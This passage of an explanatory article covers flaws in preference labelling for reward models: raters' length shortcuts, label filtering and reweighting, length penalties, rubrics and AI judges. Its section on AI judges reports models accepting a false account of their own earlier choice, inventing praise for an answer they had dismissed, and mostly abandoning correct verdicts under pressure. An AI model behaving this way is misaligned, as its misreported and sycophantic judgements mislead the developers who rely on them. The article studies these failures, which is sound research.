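| Training | Decisions | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Points | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
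| Training, then a different game | Decisions | 10 and 10 | No | Yes |
| Question only | Points | 9 and 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Question only | Decisions | 9 and 9 | Slightly, could be chance | Yes |

Real developers don't know the number that the first method displays, so it only proves that people can be steered. In the third row, choices fit the assumed formula better, but the learned reward got worse. In the sixth row, people who had learned the harder calculation reported more trouble focusing, so training meant to improve choices may tire raters. Most of the groups were also very small, and the statistical tests compared individual choices instead of people, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

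Rewording a question can also have unintended effects. In another version of the game, tunnels moved the vehicle to random places. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage a third formula, based on how good the expected outcome was. The only statistically significant shift was towards the decisions formula.

None of these experiments involved chatbot answers, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that their formulas are mostly the same when people judge a single response. To apply the same approach to a length rule, researchers could train raters to disregard length, or ask them which answer they would prefer if both were equally long.

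One objection is that this replaces the raters' rule with the designer's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They could separate the two because participants had learned a fixed scoring system, which the researchers could use to check the result. Chatbot developers have no such check. An instruction to disregard length would correct Ines on her fortieth pair, but it would also overrule a rater who had read both answers and wanted the extra detail.

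The objection is weak when raters stand in for the designers, as they did for InstructGPT, because learning the designers' rule is then part of the job. It is much stronger when raters are supposed to represent the public. Coyne argues that choosing raters who agree with the designers, training them on worked examples and overriding their choices all suppress the independence that the raters' authority depends on. Coyne also warns that a company can seem to pass responsibility to its raters while keeping most of the control.

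### Filtering and weighting the labels

Attention checks can catch raters who don't read the task at all, but they are less useful against shortcuts on difficult pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues report that people who pass such checks still give inconsistent ratings.

Some methods estimate how careful each rater is. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that a rater judges a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If a careful rater would choose answer A with probability p, the overall probability is

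P(chooses A) = η × p + (1 − η) / 2

This formula does not account for a careless rater who always picks the longer answer, so the estimate of η can be misleading when raters are careless in this way.

Researchers commonly filter ratings for agreement. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings of each pair of answers, on a scale from the first being much better to the second being much better. They kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points. Agreement among the remaining ratings was 0.89, where 1 is perfect, partly because the filtering had removed disagreement.

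This procedure removes individual mistakes but not a shared rule. Suppose three raters judge every pair in the worked example, and the developers keep only unanimous verdicts. They keep about 80% of the pairs in which the better answer is longer, but only 30% of those in which it is shorter. For each pair, the odds in favour of an answer among unanimous verdicts are the cube of a single rater's odds, so both weights triple, to 4.68 for quality and 3.08 for length. Length still has two-thirds as much weight as quality, and the developers have discarded most of the pairs in which the better answer is shorter, which could have revealed the rule.

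*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best label for each pair and the reliability of each rater together, alternating between them until the estimates settle. Pairs on which reliable raters agree then count for more in training. But the method has no outside standard of quality, so it can rate raters as reliable because they share a popular shortcut. Suppose six of ten raters always pick the longer answer, and the other four are careful and right 90% of the time. The longer answer always has a majority. If it is better in half the pairs, the careful raters agree with the majority 50% of the time, as if they had flipped coins, while the other six always agree with it.

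Huang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of human comparisons, training AI systems directly on the labels without a separate reward model. With one common training method, the win rate of one of Meta's Llama models on a set of difficult prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gain on the first data set came from a Qwen model trained by another method. Its win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 69% to 85%, or from 73% to 80% after a statistical adjustment for length. The adjustment raised the score before the reweighting and lowered it afterwards, as one would expect if the answers had become longer. No other comparison shows a shift of that size, and a few scores fell slightly.

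The method also classified far more pairs as ties and dropped them (29% instead of 12% on the first data set), so some of the improvement may come from leaving out close pairs, where Wu found that wrong labels do the most damage. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters for consistency with *themselves* would improve a reward model, and these results don't settle it.

### Correcting the reward model

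Developers can also leave the labels alone and subtract a penalty from the score:

corrected score = r − λ × length

Lambert thinks length and formatting biases are easier to detect and reduce in training than subtler ones such as sycophancy. The arithmetic for length is simple in the worked example, where the reward model adds 1.03 points per unit of length, so setting λ to 1.03 leaves a score based on quality alone.

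Choosing λ is the hard part because the hurried labels don't show how much of the length weight comes from haste. If haste accounted for only part of it, a penalty of 1.03 would also remove a preference that people really have. To set the penalty, developers would need labels from raters with more time, or would have to decide for themselves how much length should count.

A reward model can also have several scoring heads, which are output layers that each produce a separate number. In one design, a style head and a content head must together reproduce the raters' choices. Training pushes the style head's score to follow length and the content head's score to be uncorrelated with it, and the developers then discard the style head. When length and quality are unrelated, as in the worked example, this separates them exactly. The content head's score contains the 1.56 points for quality, and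 the style head's score contains the 1.03 for length.

The same method overcorrects when better answers tend to be longer. Suppose every rater carefully ignores length, but the better answer is longer in 80% of pairs. A score based only on quality, at 2.20 points per unit, would still correlate with length. To remove that correlation, the content head has to subtract 1.32 points per unit of length. An answer one unit better and two units longer than its rival would then score 0.44 points lower, even though no rater had taken a shortcut.

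Fein and colleagues found a similar problem in some newer reward models, which penalise correct answers for being long. Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual training carries the same risk when people like the cue. Tests of a length correction should therefore check both that the model stops rewarding padding and that it still rewards a longer answer when the extra material is useful.

### Replacing raters with AI judges

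Fatigue and hourly pay don't affect AI judges, but their judgements can still be unstable. Wu tested fifteen models, each on 200 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After a model chose an answer and explained why, Wu calmly thanked it for choosing the *other* answer and asked what made that one stronger.

Nine of the fifteen almost always corrected the mistake and accepted the false account at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 dismissed one answer as "unhelpful and repetitive". When it was then told that it had preferred that answer, it praised the answer for addressing the user's request directly.

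In another version, the models gave their first choice without explaining it. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, and for DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. These four had probably noticed the mistake before by comparing it with their written reasons. Six others still caught nearly every mistake, perhaps by going back to the answers.

Most of the judges gave in when Wu described their choice correctly but pushed them to change it. The median rate was 91.4% across the thirteen models with usable results. This matters most when judges discuss their verdicts or revise them after a challenge, and less in ordinary AI feedback, which asks for a single verdict. The fifteen models tested included small and older ones, such as GPT-4o-mini, and newer ones may hold out better. A more general concern is that the models accepted the false account more often when their first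 preference was weak. People are also most likely to fall back on a shortcut when a pair is close.

The design of the task affects AI judges too. Reiter and colleagues had seven language models label tweets and measured how stable the labels were. When the same model repeated the same task, the median agreement was 0.91, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they changed the design but kept the model, it fell to 0.76. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design. A developer who only reruns one prompt could therefore conclude that the labels are stable when another reasonable prompt would change many of them.

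Experiments on people don't predict these effects. Asking for both labels together lowered the share labelled offensive by about 6 percentage points among people but raised it by nearly 3 among the models. Presenting tweets six at a time raised the share labelled hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. Asking for a confidence score raised the share labelled offensive by 2.3 points. Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two reasonable designs for each model.

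### What a written rubric carries over

An AI judge's feedback is easier to inspect when the judge is given a rubric than when it only states a preference between two answers. With a rubric, developers can see which criterion an answer failed, test that criterion separately and remove it if it rewards padding.

The rubric still depends on its writer's judgement. Coyne makes this point about constitutional AI, where principles specific enough to guide a model also reflect some of their writers' preferences. The model then interprets those principles using what it learned from its training text. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative outside group chooses the principles. That changes whose preferences the system follows, but the group could also choose hastily.

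An AI judge can also apply a flawed rubric thousands of times. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the legal answers with the experts' rubrics, which deducted points for faults such as irrelevant material. The better answers earned more points for meeting the criteria but lost much of that advantage through deductions, perhaps because longer answers contain more that a judge can mark down. Removing the deductions substantially improved GPT-5.4's ranking of the answers but made little difference to the lawyers' own scores, so the same rubric can give different results when an AI judge applies it.

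Checking a rubric against ordinary human choices, as RUBRIC-ARROW does, can bring back raters' shortcuts. *CLR-voyance* (2026) describes a safeguard for medical questions. Experts edit the rubric while the AI system's answer is hidden, so they can't adapt the criteria to suit it. The software then reveals the answer and locks the rubric. The experts can still go back and revise the rubric after reading the answer. This lets them fix faulty criteria, but it also lets the answer influence their changes. A record of each revision would show which criteria the experts wrote before they saw the answer.
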